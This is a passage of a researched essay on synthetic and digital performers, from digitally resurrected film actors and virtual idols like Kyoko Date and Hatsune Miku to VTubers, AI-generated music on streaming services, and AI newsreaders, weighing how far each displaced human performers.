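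In 2001 the Korean company ShinCine announced *Dragon Warrior*, the most expensive plan of the period, in which a digital Bruce Lee with a computer-modelled voice would act opposite living performers. ShinCine had bought the rights from the company that Lee's widow and daughter ran. The South China Morning Post reported that ShinCine hoped to launch the film within three years, and the animation site AWN put the budget at $50 million. The film never appeared. Lee's digital likeness, like Dietrich's, was used in advertising, and by 2015 it had starred in a commercial for Johnnie Walker whisky, according to the Taipei Times (2015).

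### James Dean in *Finding Jack*

In November 2019 Magic City Films announced that James Dean, who died in 1955, would appear in *Finding Jack*, a drama set during the Vietnam War. The company had obtained the rights from Dean's family and planned to create a realistic full-body digital copy of him, with another actor supplying the voice. The copy would appear in 30% to 40% of the film, according to *James Dean's Family Said to Be "Fully Supportive" of Actor's CGI Likeness* (2019). The planned release date was Veterans Day 2020, according to No Film School's *James Dean to Star in New Movie Because Hubris*.

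Actors including Chris Evans and Elijah Wood protested the plan to put a computer-generated James Dean in a film. The director, Anton Ernst, replied in the Los Angeles Times' *Director says James Dean CGI film is still on despite backlash* (2019) that the industry's response had been "overwhelmingly positive". Two months later Travis Cloyd, who was leading the revival, said his company would offer the digital Dean for films, television and video games. Associated Press' *James Dean revival spurs debate on raising the digital dead* (2020) described the aim as a whole new career for Dean.

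By September 2021 the producers had cancelled *Finding Jack*. Cloyd and his partners were now promising *Back to Eden* for 2022, a film in which Dean returns to life and drives a Tesla, according to *James Dean may be resurrected for a new film* (Dimitropoulos, 2021). In 2023 Cloyd was still describing it as a future film, the Latin Times reported.

The Dietrich, Lee and Dean projects are not clear evidence against digital copies, because many announced films never get made, whoever is in them, and small companies with uncertain financing lose more projects than studios do. A fair comparison would set these films against other independent projects at the same stage. The three projects do show that a signed licence and a press release are weak evidence that a copy will ever appear on screen.

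### The performers behind successful copies

Audiences have seen many digital copies of real performers, including in some of the most successful films of their years. A person nearly always acted the part beneath the digital likeness.

| Film | Performer copied | Who acted the part | Worldwide ticket sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TRON: Legacy* (2010) | Jeff Bridges, made younger | Bridges, with a stand-in on set | About $400 million |
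| *Furious 7* (2015) | Paul Walker, who died during production | Walker, then his brothers | About $1.5 billion |
| *Rogue One* (2016) | Peter Cushing, who died in 1994 | Guy Henry | About $1.1 billion |
| *Indiana Jones and the Dial of Destiny* (2023) | Harrison Ford, made younger | Ford | About $380 million |
| *Alien: Romulus* (2024) | Ian Holm, who died in 2020 | Daniel Betts and puppeteers | About $350 million |
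| *Here* (2024) | Tom Hanks and Robin Wright, made younger | Hanks and Wright | About $16 million |

These sales are poor evidence of how audiences responded to the digital copies. *Rogue One* is a *Star Wars* film and would have sold tickets with any actor as Grand Moff Tarkin, Cushing's old role. *Here* failed at the box office although its digitally de-aged faces were more convincing than the one in *TRON: Legacy*.

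According to Film Comment, the English actor Guy Henry played Tarkin, and the effects team mapped Cushing's face over his. The role therefore employed one actor, as it would have if the studio had openly recast it. But Henry lost exposure, since a performer whose face nobody sees can hardly become famous for the part. Some viewers also disliked the result. Panpaliya writes in *The Ethics of CGI and Deepfakes in the Film Industry* that audiences felt odd watching a man who had died 22 years earlier.

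It took many people to recreate Ian Holm for a short appearance in *Alien: Romulus*. The director, Fede Alvarez, wanted a damaged android with Holm's face, and Holm's widow approved. Technicians built a mechanical figure in his likeness, and puppeteers supplied 80% to 90% of its movement. The actor Daniel Betts performed the part with the cast, and software then made his voice sound like Holm's. Digital artists retouched the eyes and mouth. In a 2024 *Los Angeles Times* article, Alvarez said it was "much cheaper to just hire an actor" and that the method was never going to be convenient.

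De-ageing, which makes an actor look younger on screen, keeps the original performer in the part. For *TRON: Legacy*, the effects company Digital Domain took a cast of Jeff Bridges's head and recorded a library of his facial shapes. On set he spoke his lines wearing a rig with four cameras, then walked off so that the crew could shoot the scene with a stand-in. Software matched the recorded movements to the library but could not distinguish a happy smile from a sad one, so animators corrected the expressions by watching Bridges. Eric Barba, who led the work, said that if anybody else moved the face, "it instantly stops being Jeff" (Woodward 2010, *The AI List*). He also saw no reason why film-makers could not some day bring back some of the great names.

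The actors who lose work to de-ageing are usually younger and often unknown. Robert De Niro made his name partly as the young Vito Corleone in *The Godfather Part II* (1974), a character Marlon Brando had played as an old man. In *The Irishman* (2019), De Niro, by then in his seventies, played his own character's younger self with the help of digital effects. Nobody can identify the actor who would otherwise have had that part, which is probably one reason de-ageing has caused less protest than digitally recreating dead performers.

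Two old forecasts about de-ageing proved largely right. Stentz suggested in 1998 that studios might use the new tools to make Harrison Ford younger for further Indiana Jones films, and Disney did so in 2023. Zemeckis helped fulfil his own forecast by directing *Here*, in which generative AI made Hanks look decades younger. Hanks, who had dreaded digital actors, played a character from his teens to old age.

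Digital copies of performers have had their clearest commercial success in concerts. ABBA Voyage opened in London in May 2022, in an arena built for it, with digital versions of the four singers as they looked in the late 1970s. The real singers, then in their seventies, performed the songs for five weeks in motion-capture suits in front of about 160 cameras. Younger doubles did some of the dancing, and a live band plays at every show. The production cost about £140 million to create and sold more than a million tickets in its first year.

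Producers had already toured holograms of dead singers, including Maria Callas in 2018, Roy Orbison and Buddy Holly in 2019 and Whitney Houston in 2020. All these shows used the singers' own recorded vocals. For the Callas show, producers removed the original orchestra from her recordings and hired a live orchestra to accompany them.

### Val Kilmer

Generative AI can copy a dead actor without a living actor playing him. The main test so far is *As Deep as the Grave*, an independent film about archaeologists in the American Southwest in the 1920s. The director, Coerte Voorhees, had cast Val Kilmer as Father Fintan, a Catholic priest and Native American spiritualist, but Kilmer was too ill to film any scenes and died in 2025. His estate agreed to a digital replica and received payment, according to Associated Press' *An AI-rendered Val Kilmer will posthumously appear in a new film* (2026).

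Voorhees and his brother John, the producer, told Reuters (2026) that they had used archival footage, photographs and voice recordings to help create the performance. That description doesn't rule out a stand-in, so a performer could have driven part of the role. According to VMAN SEA's *Can an AI Digital Ghost Truly Lead a Film?*, the copy is on screen for over an hour and resembles Kilmer at the height of his fame in the 1990s.

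The copy took a large role from another actor only if the brothers would otherwise have found the money to film the scenes with somebody else. They might instead have released an earlier cut, which eWeek's *AI Brings Val Kilmer Back for One Final Performance in New Drama* reported had left the character out. Voorhees says he designed the part around Kilmer, which makes it more likely that no actor lost a role, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

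The trailer drew comments such as "terrifying" and "disgusting" in April 2026. *Full Scene of AI-Generated Val Kilmer Called "Impressive" By Some* (Outlaw, 2026) reported a more even split over a three-minute clip in December, with some viewers impressed and others calling it soulless. Voorhees told Reuters that audiences would not be able to tell that the performance in the finished film was not human. This will be hard to test, because the publicity has told nearly everyone. He also predicted "an *Avatar* moment or a *Star Wars* moment", as The A.V. Club's *Cinematic necromancers say AI Val Kilmer could be "an Avatar moment"* (2026) reported. He explained this as showing people something they had not seen before, which is much easier than matching those films' ticket sales. The film will almost certainly not do that. In March the producers hoped for a 2026 release, but ABC News' *AI-generated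 Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026) now gives 2027.

Kilmer had used the technology himself while he was alive, as a way to keep working despite illness. After throat cancer treatment took his natural voice, he had an AI company recreate it, and the makers of *Top Gun: Maverick* (2022) digitally altered his voice in his last screen role.

His film also weakens Alvarez's claim that copying the dead would never be convenient. Two years after *Alien: Romulus*, an independent production stuck in post-production for years could create over an hour of footage of a dead star.

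### Why studios copied famous faces

A digital copy of a real performer benefits from audiences' existing attachment to that performer. Aki Ross's distributor had to explain who she was, whereas nobody had to explain Tarkin or ABBA. This attachment fades, however. Jason Donati, an animator who teaches at Northeastern University, told Dimitropoulos that only one in ten of his 21-year-old students would know who James Dean was. Audiences also seem to be attached to characters and songs as much as to faces. Most of the copies in the table continue a role or a series that audiences knew, while *Finding Jack* and *Dragon Warrior* put a known performer in a new story. Large studios also made most of the successful copies, so their money may explain the success as much as the familiar stories do.

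Using a real performer's likeness usually requires a licence, which lets the performer or the heirs refuse or be paid. In 2015 Bruce Lee's estate sought legal action to keep a digital Lee out of the film *Ip Man 3*, and a living actor, Danny Chan, played him in the finished film. The comedian Robin Williams signed a deed barring any use of his likeness for 25 years after his death. Others welcome the income. Richard Rionda Del Castro, the co-producer of *Back to Eden*, told Dimitropoulos that an actor who licensed his image would no longer have to fly to Japan for a two-day commercial and "could get paid and stay home".

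The same licence can hurt the performers who might have been hired instead. Daniel Green of Carnegie Mellon University objected that living actors would have to compete with famous ones from earlier eras. Cloyd conceded that his film would eliminate some acting jobs but said that each one lost would be replaced by at least 100 for sculptors of digital noses, voice specialists and other technologists. If he was right, a digital copy was hardly a cheap substitute for an actor in 2021. Generative tools reduce the number of people needed to make a copy, which makes copies more attractive to producers and creates fewer new jobs.

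### Crowds, stunts and scanned extras

Producers first replaced extras, who have no famous face to license. *Gladiator* (2000) used digital copies of both extras and a well-known actor. Oliver Reed died during the shoot, and Ridley Scott finished his few remaining scenes with a body double and a digitally constructed face, according to Backstage. The work cost about $3.2 million for some two minutes of film, and Reed received a posthumous nomination for a BAFTA, the British film award. Reed's copy became famous, but few viewers thought about the roughly 35,000 digital spectators who joined about 2,000 live extras in the Colosseum. The effects company made the digital crowd by filming a small number of people from several angles and copying them into the stands.

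When UPI covered Smith's forecast in 2002, it described the crowds in *Gladiator* and the falling passengers in *Titanic* as actors whom computers had already replaced. The digital figures did take the place of actors on screen, but it is much less clear that they took paid work from anyone, because no producer would have hired 35,000 people to fill the Colosseum. The Los Angeles Times made the same point in 1999 about *Forrest Gump*, *Contact* and *In the Line of Fire*, which used digital crowds where cost and logistics ruled out human ones. Digital doubles likewise perform some feats that stunt performers used to do, such as walking through fire, and others that no person could do.

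Neither article gives the number of paid days that extras lost. A good estimate would need payroll records to compare how many days of background work films of similar size and genre paid for before and after digital crowds became cheap. Counting digital figures would greatly overstate the loss, while relying on the lack of complaints from named actors would understate it.

Scanning makes the loss easier to see, because it starts with people the producer has already hired. Suppose a courtroom drama needs 200 spectators for ten days. Filming them in person takes 2,000 paid days. If the company scans all 200 on the first day and generates them for the other nine, it pays for only 200. The extras would probably have been paid for the other 1,800 days, since the company had found both the people and the money to hire them. During the 2023 actors' strike, the union accused the studios of wanting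 to scan extras for one day's pay and use the copies indefinitely, which the studios denied. The contract that ended the strike requires consent and payment for such scans. In Britain, members of the actors' union Equity have since voted to refuse body scans on set, according to eWeek.

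## Virtual singers, streamers and AI recording artists

In 1996 the Japanese talent agency HoriPro launched Kyoko Date, a computer-generated teenage pop singer, as the world's first virtual idol. Idols in Japan are young performers whom agencies train and market as much for their personality as for their singing. HoriPro started with the singer's appearance, although music should have been easier to automate than film because a record doesn't show the singer's face or body.

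### Kyoko Date

The graphics company Visual Science Laboratory built Date from 40,000 polygons, the flat shapes that make up a computer model. The Independent reported that the work took 18 months and that the face alone needed ten programmers. People still did the performing, with one woman singing, a radio actress handling the "live" interviews, and dancers supplying the movements through motion capture.

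Yoshitaka Hori, who ran the project, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Sirens of Cyberspace* in 1998 that a virtual performer would not age or throw tantrums, could master any language and could appear in several places at once. He also found it scary that virtual people might one day be so efficient "that some real people aren't needed anymore". Date's manager, Yoshitaka Osawa, argued in The Independent's *Virtual pop idol drives men wild* that a computer animation could do an idol's job because other people already wrote most idols' songs and designed their images.

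Two other forecasts were easier to check. A columnist in The Independent expected that once Date went out of fashion, HoriPro would sack the people behind her, remake the character and return to the charts. *Kyoko* (Forrest, 1997) quoted a sceptic, Bob Fisher of R&S Records, who said that if Date succeeded, the agency would have to find a live artist to represent her.

Date's first single, "Love Communication", sold fewer than 30,000 copies, although press coverage in early 1997 made her look like a great success. Namie Amuro, whose style Date followed, sold more than two million copies of a single released three months later. The 1997 conference abstract *Girls as Avatar* describes Date as one of the most famous girls in Japan. Hori told The Japan Times (*Virtual idol breaks new ground in cyberspace project*, 1997) that ordinary newcomers could never have attracted so much attention at home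 and abroad.

HoriPro then did something close to what the columnist had predicted. It gave Date a new voice, renamed her DK-97 and released a second single in July 1997, but she did not return to the charts. Relaunches in South Korea in 1999, in online lectures in 2001 and in the virtual world Second Life in 2007 also failed. Fisher's forecast was conditional on Date's success, so it was never tested.

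Steven Poole's book *Trigger Happy* blames Date's failure on her realism, on the grounds that fans of game and comic characters preferred simplified figures. The success of Shiori Fujisaki, the cartoon heroine of a dating game, supports this, as her CD came out two weeks after Date's and was a hit. But Yuki Terai, a three-dimensional computer-generated character, was also a great success a few years later, with a record, a television commercial and four DVDs by 2001, according to Metropolis' *Virtual Idols*. Fujisaki had already appeared in a game and Terai in a manga, while Date, like Aki Ross, was new to audiences.

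Her stage appearances also cost HoriPro several million yen each (tens of thousands of dollars), far more than it would have paid a human newcomer. Black points out in *Digital Bodies and Disembodied Voices* that images of living women were much cheaper to make and remained more popular.

### How Vocaloid makes a voice sing

The instrument maker Yamaha took the opposite approach and sold a voice that was not tied to a star. Its Vocaloid software, first released in 2004, later became the basis of the virtual singer Hatsune Miku. Hideki Kenmochi, who led Vocaloid's development, recalled in the University of Tsukuba's *MAST vol.16* (2015) that he had worked on speech synthesis at a joint venture between Yamaha and a Belgian company.

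In the versions of the 2000s, a song came together in five steps:

1. A singer records long strings of meaningless syllables at several pitches. The strings cover the transitions from one sound to the next, which are harder to fake than held vowels. Japanese needs roughly 500 of these transitions at each pitch, and English several times as many.
2. Engineers cut the recordings into labelled fragments, such as the moment when an "s" opens into an "o".
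3. The user places notes on a grid and types a syllable under each. For *sora* ("sky") on two notes, the software fetches the transition from silence to "s", then "s" to "o", a held "o", "o" to "r", "r" to "a", a held "a", and "a" to silence.
4. The software moves each fragment to the right pitch. A semitone multiplies a note's frequency by $2^{1/12}$, so raising a recorded 220 Hz note by two semitones gives $220 \times 2^{2/12} \approx 247$ Hz.
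5. The software smooths the joins, stretches the held vowels to fill the notes, and starts each consonant slightly early so that the vowel lands on the beat.

The fourth step has to change the pitch without changing the vowel. A sung note contains overtones at multiples of its frequency, and the ear recognises a vowel by which frequency bands are loud. If the software moved everything up together, the singer would sound like a speeded-up tape, as on Alvin and the Chipmunks records. Vocaloid therefore moves the overtones but leaves the loud and quiet bands where they were.

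The synthesized vocal sounds flat until the user draws in vibrato, breath and changes of volume. Nobody sings the song, so the performance strictly has no performer, but the user shapes it note by note, as an animator shapes a hand-built face.

### Hatsune Miku and the singers

When Vocaloid was new, the press was most interested in copying famous voices. In November 2003 the *New York Times* headlined its article on the software "Could I Get That Song in Elvis, Please?" The forecast came true, but later than expected. In 2019 the Japanese broadcaster NHK used a newer Yamaha system, based on machine learning, to present a new song in the voice of Hibari Misora, who had died thirty years earlier. Convincing copies that anyone could make at home arrived in about 2023, the year of the fake Drake song.

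Vocaloid's commercial success came from an invented singer. Crypton Future Media, a music software company in Sapporo, released Hatsune Miku in August 2007, with the voice of the actress Saki Fujita. A thousand copies was then a good sale for software of this kind, and Miku sold tens of thousands within about a year. Users have since released more than 100,000 songs with the software. In 2010 an album of songs featuring Miku topped the Japanese weekly chart with about 23,000 copies, which is fewer than Kyoko Date's failed single sold in total. (Record sales had fallen a long way in between, so a chart position from one decade says little about another.)

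Miku has given concerts since 2009 as an animation projected in front of a live band. She opened for Lady Gaga in 2014 and appeared at the Coachella festival in California in 2024. Magical Mirai, an annual Miku event that began in 2013, drew 30,000 visitors in 2017, according to the Japan Foundation's *What does Hatsune Miku embody?* (2018).

The careers of Vocaloid songwriters are the best evidence on whether the software displaced singers, and several of them went on to write for human voices. Kenshi Yonezu began by posting Vocaloid songs under the name Hachi, then started singing his own material and became one of the best-selling artists in Japan. Ayase, another Vocaloid songwriter, formed the duo Yoasobi with a human singer, Lilas Ikuta, whose "Yoru ni Kakeru" was Billboard Japan's top song of 2020. The singer Ado first attracted attention with covers of Vocaloid songs, and a Vocaloid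 songwriter wrote her breakthrough hit, "Usseewa". These songwriters used the software to get their songs heard before any singer would take them on, and human singers then had more songs to sing.

Some singers probably did lose work. A songwriter who once paid someone to sing a demo for a publisher can now use software. The loss is hard to measure because nobody counts demo sessions, and demo singers, like the extras replaced by digital crowds, have no fans to notice their absence.

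### Why Miku succeeded

A common explanation is that Miku was both an instrument people used to make their own music and a character any fan could draw, animate or write for. Crypton encouraged this by letting fans publish non-commercial work with the character. Days after the release, a fan's video showed a small cartoon Miku waving a leek to a Finnish polka, and the leek has been her emblem since.

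Vocaloid is unusually good for testing this kind of explanation because companies sold many voices for the same software. The first English voices, Leon and Lola, fit the explanation because they were instruments without a developed character, and they sold poorly. Kyoko Date also fits, since she was a character that nobody could play as an instrument.

Kaito, a male voice that Crypton released in 2006, worked in much the same way as Miku and also had a drawing on the box, yet it reportedly sold about 500 copies in its first year. It sold well after Miku became popular, although the software and the drawing had not changed. The voices' success therefore also depended on a crowd of people sharing songs in one place, which the Japanese video site Niconico provided after opening to the public in early 2007.

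The quality of the voice seems to have mattered less. Later products sang more realistically but did not overtake Miku in popularity. Users of an online forum invented Kasane Teto as an April Fools' joke in 2008 and gave her a voice in free software, and she is still popular. "Mesmerizer", a 2024 song for Miku and Teto, has more than 100 million views on YouTube.

### VTubers and virtual pop groups

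VTubers are also animated characters, but human performers play them. A camera tracks the performer's face, software moves the avatar to match, and viewers hear the performer talk, joke and sing live. The first star of the genre, Kizuna AI, appeared on YouTube in late 2016. The voice actress Nozomi Kasuga played the character, who was supposed to be an artificial intelligence.

In 2019 the company behind Kizuna AI tried using several voice actresses for the character, a plan close to the one The Independent's columnist had foreseen for Date. Fans protested, and the company returned to Kasuga, whose name it made public in 2020. The agencies that now dominate the business normally retire a character when the performer leaves. COVER, which runs the Hololive group of VTubers, did so in May 2025 with Gawr Gura, a shark girl with more than four million subscribers. COVER owned the character and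 could have hired someone else to play her, so its decision to retire her suggests that its managers think the audience comes for the performer.

COVER's revenue was about ¥43 billion in the year to March 2025, and its rival Anycolor's was about the same in the year to April. Their combined revenue was roughly $570 million, from fewer than 300 performers. Music is a growing part of the business. COVER managed more than 1,000 songs by the end of March 2026, and a growing number of its performers release albums or hold solo concerts, according to COVER's *Bringing Talents’ Emotions to Life Through Music*. HoriPro also introduced a VTuber in 2018, Kyoko's fictional daughter Ayano Date.

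Virtual pop groups have also grown by employing people. Human performers in motion-capture suits sing and dance as the five cartoon members of the South Korean boy band Plave. The band's mini-album *Caligo Pt.1* sold more than a million copies in its first week in February 2025. The biggest hit by an invented group is "Golden", from the animated film *KPop Demon Hunters*, which spent eight weeks at the top of the main US singles chart in 2025. Three women, Ejae, Audrey Nuna and Rei Ami, sang it.

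The effect on a performer's career depends on whether the company reveals who is singing. Plave's performers are anonymous, so like Guy Henry, who acted under Peter Cushing's face, they are paid but gain little fame of their own. The singers of "Golden" performed it on television under their own names.

### Neuro-sama

Neuro-sama, a VTuber with no human performer, is the main exception. A British programmer who calls himself Vedal launched it on the streaming site Twitch in December 2022. A language model generates replies to viewers' messages, a synthetic voice speaks them, and other software plays video games. Within weeks, Twitch suspended the channel over a remark questioning whether the Holocaust happened.

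The channel recovered. Around New Year 2025 it broke the Twitch record for a Hype Train, a short burst of paid subscriptions and donations. A year later, after another long fundraising stream, it reportedly had about 160,000 paying subscribers, more than any other active channel on the site. If Vedal keeps about $2.50 from each subscription, the channel earned him about $400,000 a month at its peak. In 1998 Hori had said that virtual people might become so efficient that some real ones were no longer needed, and this channel's star does not need a human performer to supply its voice.

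People still appear in the show. Vedal often argues with Neuro-sama, appearing as a turtle, and human VTubers come on as guests and sing duets with it. Much of the comedy depends on how they react. Neuro-sama has had many imitators, but none is known to have come close to its audience. Its success shows that a streamer without a human performer can succeed, but one channel is little evidence of how often that will happen. There is no data on whether its subscribers would otherwise have paid a human streamer.

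### AI recording artists

Vocaloid users had to compose a song before the software could sing it, but users of music generators such as Suno and Udio can type a sentence and get a finished recording with vocals. In the summer of 2025 the Velvet Sundown, which had been presented as a rock band, passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify before its makers described it as a synthetic music project.

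The acts that reached the charts over the following months differ a good deal in how much people contributed.

| Act | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xania Monet | Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes the lyrics; Suno generates the music and voice | No. 1 on Billboard's R&B digital sales chart (2025), then a place on a Billboard radio chart |
| Breaking Rust | Little known beyond a songwriting credit | No. 1 on Billboard's country digital sales chart (November 2025) |
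| Haven, "I Run" | Two producers made the song and one sang it; AI turned his voice into a woman's | Streaming services removed it; a version with a human singer then charted in Britain |
| Jacub | A team of songwriters and producers; AI generated the voice | Topped Spotify's Swedish chart (January 2026) |

The Billboard number ones are weak evidence of popularity because few Americans still buy downloads. Breaking Rust needed only about 3,000 sales to lead the country chart. Monet's place on the radio chart is stronger evidence, because radio stations had to choose to play her. ArtistDirect's *AI Music Ecosystem Expands* (2026) reported that Jacub's song drew more than five million Spotify streams in a few weeks. Sweden's record industry body excluded the song from the official national chart because AI had generated so much of it. A forecast that an AI-generated song would top that chart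 would therefore have failed because of a rule, however popular the song was, so resolution criteria for an AI hit need to specify which chart counts.

None of these acts clearly took a singer's job. Jones might have kept writing poems if she had needed to pay for a singer and a studio. The producers of "I Run" later hired a vocalist, Kaitlin Aragon, to replace the AI voice.

Hallwood Media, a music company run by a former major-label executive, signed Monet in 2025 in a deal reportedly worth about $3 million. The major labels' best-known deals are with companies that make AI music tools. Universal settled its lawsuit against Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license music to it, and Warner reached similar agreements with Udio and Suno the next month. ArtistDirect also reported that Universal had partnered with the chip company Nvidia, and that a coalition of artists' representatives had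 published an open letter, "Say No to Suno", in February 2026.

Suno was earning about $200 million a year by November 2025, mostly from people who pay to make songs. That supports half of the explanation for Miku. So far, music generators have made more money as tools for making songs than by producing stars.

### Uploads, listening and fraud

Deezer, a French streaming service, has published the longest series of figures on AI-generated music. In the table below, the April 2025 figures come from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, and the January 2026 figures come from Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. The April 2026 figures come from Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), and the October figures come from Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). The last column is calculated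 from the other two.

| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of daily uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 20,000 | 18% | About 91,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | About 94,000 |
| April 2026 | Almost 75,000 | 44% | About 95,000 |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | Under 90,000 on those days |

AI-generated uploads more than quadrupled in eighteen months, while the number of other tracks barely changed. At least by number of uploads, generated songs have so far added to human ones rather than replaced them. The "other" column includes songs made partly with AI and any generated tracks that Deezer's software missed. Euronews' *Fast 40 Prozent der im Juli 2026 weltweit erschienenen Musik nutzt KI* (2026) reported a study in which almost 40% of the music released worldwide in July 2026 used AI. Although this measure is broader,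 the figure is below the share of fully generated tracks that Deezer reported for the same month, so the two must be counting different sets of music.

Fully AI-generated tracks get between 1% and 3% of streams on Deezer, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. If 85% were fraudulent, genuine listening to these tracks made up about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. The share is similar on Apple Music, where fully AI-generated tracks made up more than a third of monthly uploads in August 2026 but drew less than 0.5% of listening, according to *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* (Alston, 2026).

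Deezer keeps generated tracks out of its recommendations and credits this policy for the low listening figure. Apple had chosen to label them instead of hiding or demoting them, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *苹果 Apple Music 不想放过任何一首 AI 音乐* (2026), but listening on Apple Music was just as low. So weak demand, and not only Deezer's filter, probably explains much of the gap.

Barmack (2026), in *Apple Music's Big AI Test*, suggests that demand is weak because fans fall in love with artists and not only with songs. That fits the VTuber agencies' practice of retiring characters. It fits less well with the evidence that most people can't hear the difference in blind tests, since listeners who don't know a singer is generated can still become attached to that singer.

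Comparing generated tracks' third of uploads with their half a percent of listening also exaggerates their failure, because uploads are all new, while most listening goes to older songs, nearly all of them by humans. If a quarter of listening goes to recent releases, and all listening to generated tracks falls within that quarter, then 0.45% of total listening would be 1.8% of listening to new music. That is still small, but the share of new music is the better figure to watch, because new human singers have to enter that market.

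Many people hear some generated music without knowing it. Wendel (2026) reported in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 74% of streaming users in eight countries thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, but that 57% of the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026 had at least one such track. The 57% figure is compatible with AI music's tiny share of listening, because a single track is enough for someone to be counted. If someone's playlists hold 500 songs and each has a 0.17% chance of being generated, the chance of finding at least one is $1 - 0.9983^{500} \approx 57\%$.

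Streaming fraud takes money from human musicians even when they lose no listeners. Streaming services generally pay royalties from a shared pool in proportion to streams. If a pool of €1 million were shared among 100 million genuine streams, each stream would earn one cent. If a fraudster then uploaded thousands of generated songs and had bots play them two million times in total, the fraudster would collect about €19,600, and everyone else's streams would earn about 2% less. Generated songs make this easier to hide because the bots can spread their plays over so many tracks that no single one looks suspicious. US prosecutors charged a North Carolina musician in 2024 with taking more than $10 million this way. Deezer says it withholds payment for the fraudulent streams it detects, so the loss depends on what it and other services miss. Deezer also sells its detection software to other companies,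 so it has a reason to stress the problem.

Streaming services are tightening their rules on AI music. Apple will label any track with a material AI contribution "Made With AI", and Spotify has said it will label AI artists and keep them out of its recommendations. Tidal is banning fully generated music, according to *AI-Generated Music* (Grace L., 2026), and Deezer is adding a switch that removes it from a user's search results. But labels depend on detection or honest disclosure. In December 2026, *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows* (Lee, 2026) reported that well-known AI artists such as Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue had gone unlabelled on Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube. The bans and filters will also make listening figures harder to interpret. If Tidal's ban works, generated music's share of listening there will fall to zero,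 whatever its subscribers would have chosen.

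## Virtual influencers, models and presenters

Forecasters have expected computers to take over the jobs of singers, catalogue models and newsreaders, usually because a synthetic performer doesn't need sleep, age or ask for higher pay. Audiences differ in how much they care who is performing. A fan may follow a singer for years, but few shoppers could name a model in an online catalogue. Newsreaders fall somewhere in between, since viewers know their faces but tune in for the news.

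### Ananova

The Press Association, a British news agency, launched Ananova, a green-haired virtual newsreader, on a website of the same name in April 2000. The Irish Times' *Cyber babe will give news on net* reported that it would deliver breaking news much faster than any human, 24 hours a day. CBS News' *Sexy Cyber-Anchor Debuts Online* reported that its makers also planned to put it on televisions, mobile phones and watches with screens. But Mark Hird, Ananova's publishing director, said in Design Week's *Virtual newscaster goes on air* that it "was not designed to replace TV newsreaders".

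*Animated Anchors* (Donelan, 2000) described how a virtual newsreader worked. Editors shortened agency stories, rewrote them for speaking and tagged them with emotions. A speech synthesiser then read the text, and other software moved the lips and face to match. A bulletin took about 15 seconds to prepare for preview. The software did the newsreader's job but gave the editors more work.

*Move over, Dan Rather* reported that the Ananova site had 1.6 million visitors in its first weeks. News On 6's *Ananova* (2000) reported mixed reviews of the character's jerky face and robotic voice. In July 2000 the mobile phone company Orange agreed to buy the business for £95 million, which The Register (2000) considered a lot for a weak brand. Orange retired the character in 2004 but kept the written news service going until 2009, which suggests that most visitors came for the news. Phones and watches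 did eventually read the news aloud, mostly without showing a face.

Kenn Raaf, manager of a rival, 1KTV in Los Angeles, told Donelan's magazine that he hoped to have ten regional sites within 18 months, with about 100,000 viewers each. In its first two months the company shipped 3,500 of the CDs that viewers needed, or 3.5% of the target for a single site. Nothing suggests that the other nine sites ever opened. Ezra Shapiro, a journalism professor, told the magazine that nobody would want to hear about an air crash from a cartoon, though he said this might change as people got used to animated characters.

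### AI newsreaders since 2018

In November 2018 the Chinese state news agency Xinhua and the search company Sogou presented digital replicas of two Xinhua newsreaders, Qiu Hao and Zhang Zhao. Sogou trained the replicas on recordings of the two men, and an editor only had to type in a script for them to read.

Journalists expected more from AI newsreaders than the developers did. Cadell (2018), in *And now for something completely different*, wrote that Chinese newsreaders might have some new competition, and Steger (2019) wrote in Quartz that China was making strides "in making human journalists obsolete". Chen Wei of Sogou said in Sixth Tone's *AI Anchors* that the replicas would assist humans, not replace them, though a social media user quoted in the same article thought newsreaders would lose their jobs. Sogou's main commercial claim, made by the head of its voice division, Wang Yanfeng,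 in China Daily (2018), was that the method would greatly reduce post-production costs. None of them said when they expected these changes to happen.

Seven years later, the national network CCTV and regional stations in Zhejiang, Hunan and Shanghai had AI newsreaders, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Next-Gen TV Anchors Hustle for a Job AI Is Already Doing*. For eight nights over the Chinese New Year in 2025, a Hangzhou station used six of them for its main news programme while the human presenters went home for the holiday. One, Xiaoyu, was a copy of the presenter Liu Yuchen, who called seeing it "magical" (Zhao and Chen, 2025, *Hangzhou news program adds AI-generated hosts*).

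Han Rubing, a 26-year-old newsreader in northern China, told Sixth Tone that the Hangzhou replicas had not permanently replaced anyone. Weeks later, a programme at Han's own station announced plans to replace a human host with an AI one. Han is now training to host live interviews, because newsreaders who only read "need to pivot". So the social media user of 2018 was right about at least one job, but there is no count of how many newsreaders Chinese stations employ or hire each year. More than 10,000 people a year still apply to study broadcasting at the country's leading school, which shows that the job still attracts teenagers but not how many posts will be open when they graduate.

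Viewers have objected mainly when they thought AI had replaced journalists as well as newsreaders. When Hunan Economic Television introduced two AI newsreaders in May 2026, it labelled the broadcast "AI generated", and many people assumed that software had written the news. The China Media Project reported that two days later the station added a line explaining that only the images were generated.

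Two small Western experiments ended quickly. In Hawaii, *The Garden Island* newspaper dropped its AI newscasters, James and Rose, after two months, according to Futurism. James had reported on a vigil for massacred workers and a pumpkin giveaway in the same tone. In Poland, the public station OFF Radio Kraków dismissed its journalists and relaunched in October 2024 with AI presenters. The trial was planned for three months, but the station ended it within a week because of a public outcry, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish broadcaster shuts down AI-run radio station after a week following backlash* (2024). Euronews' *Radio station in Poland fired its journalists and replaced them with AI* (2024) reported the station's explanation that it had let the journalists go because its audience was "close to zero", in which case they might have lost their jobs even without AI.

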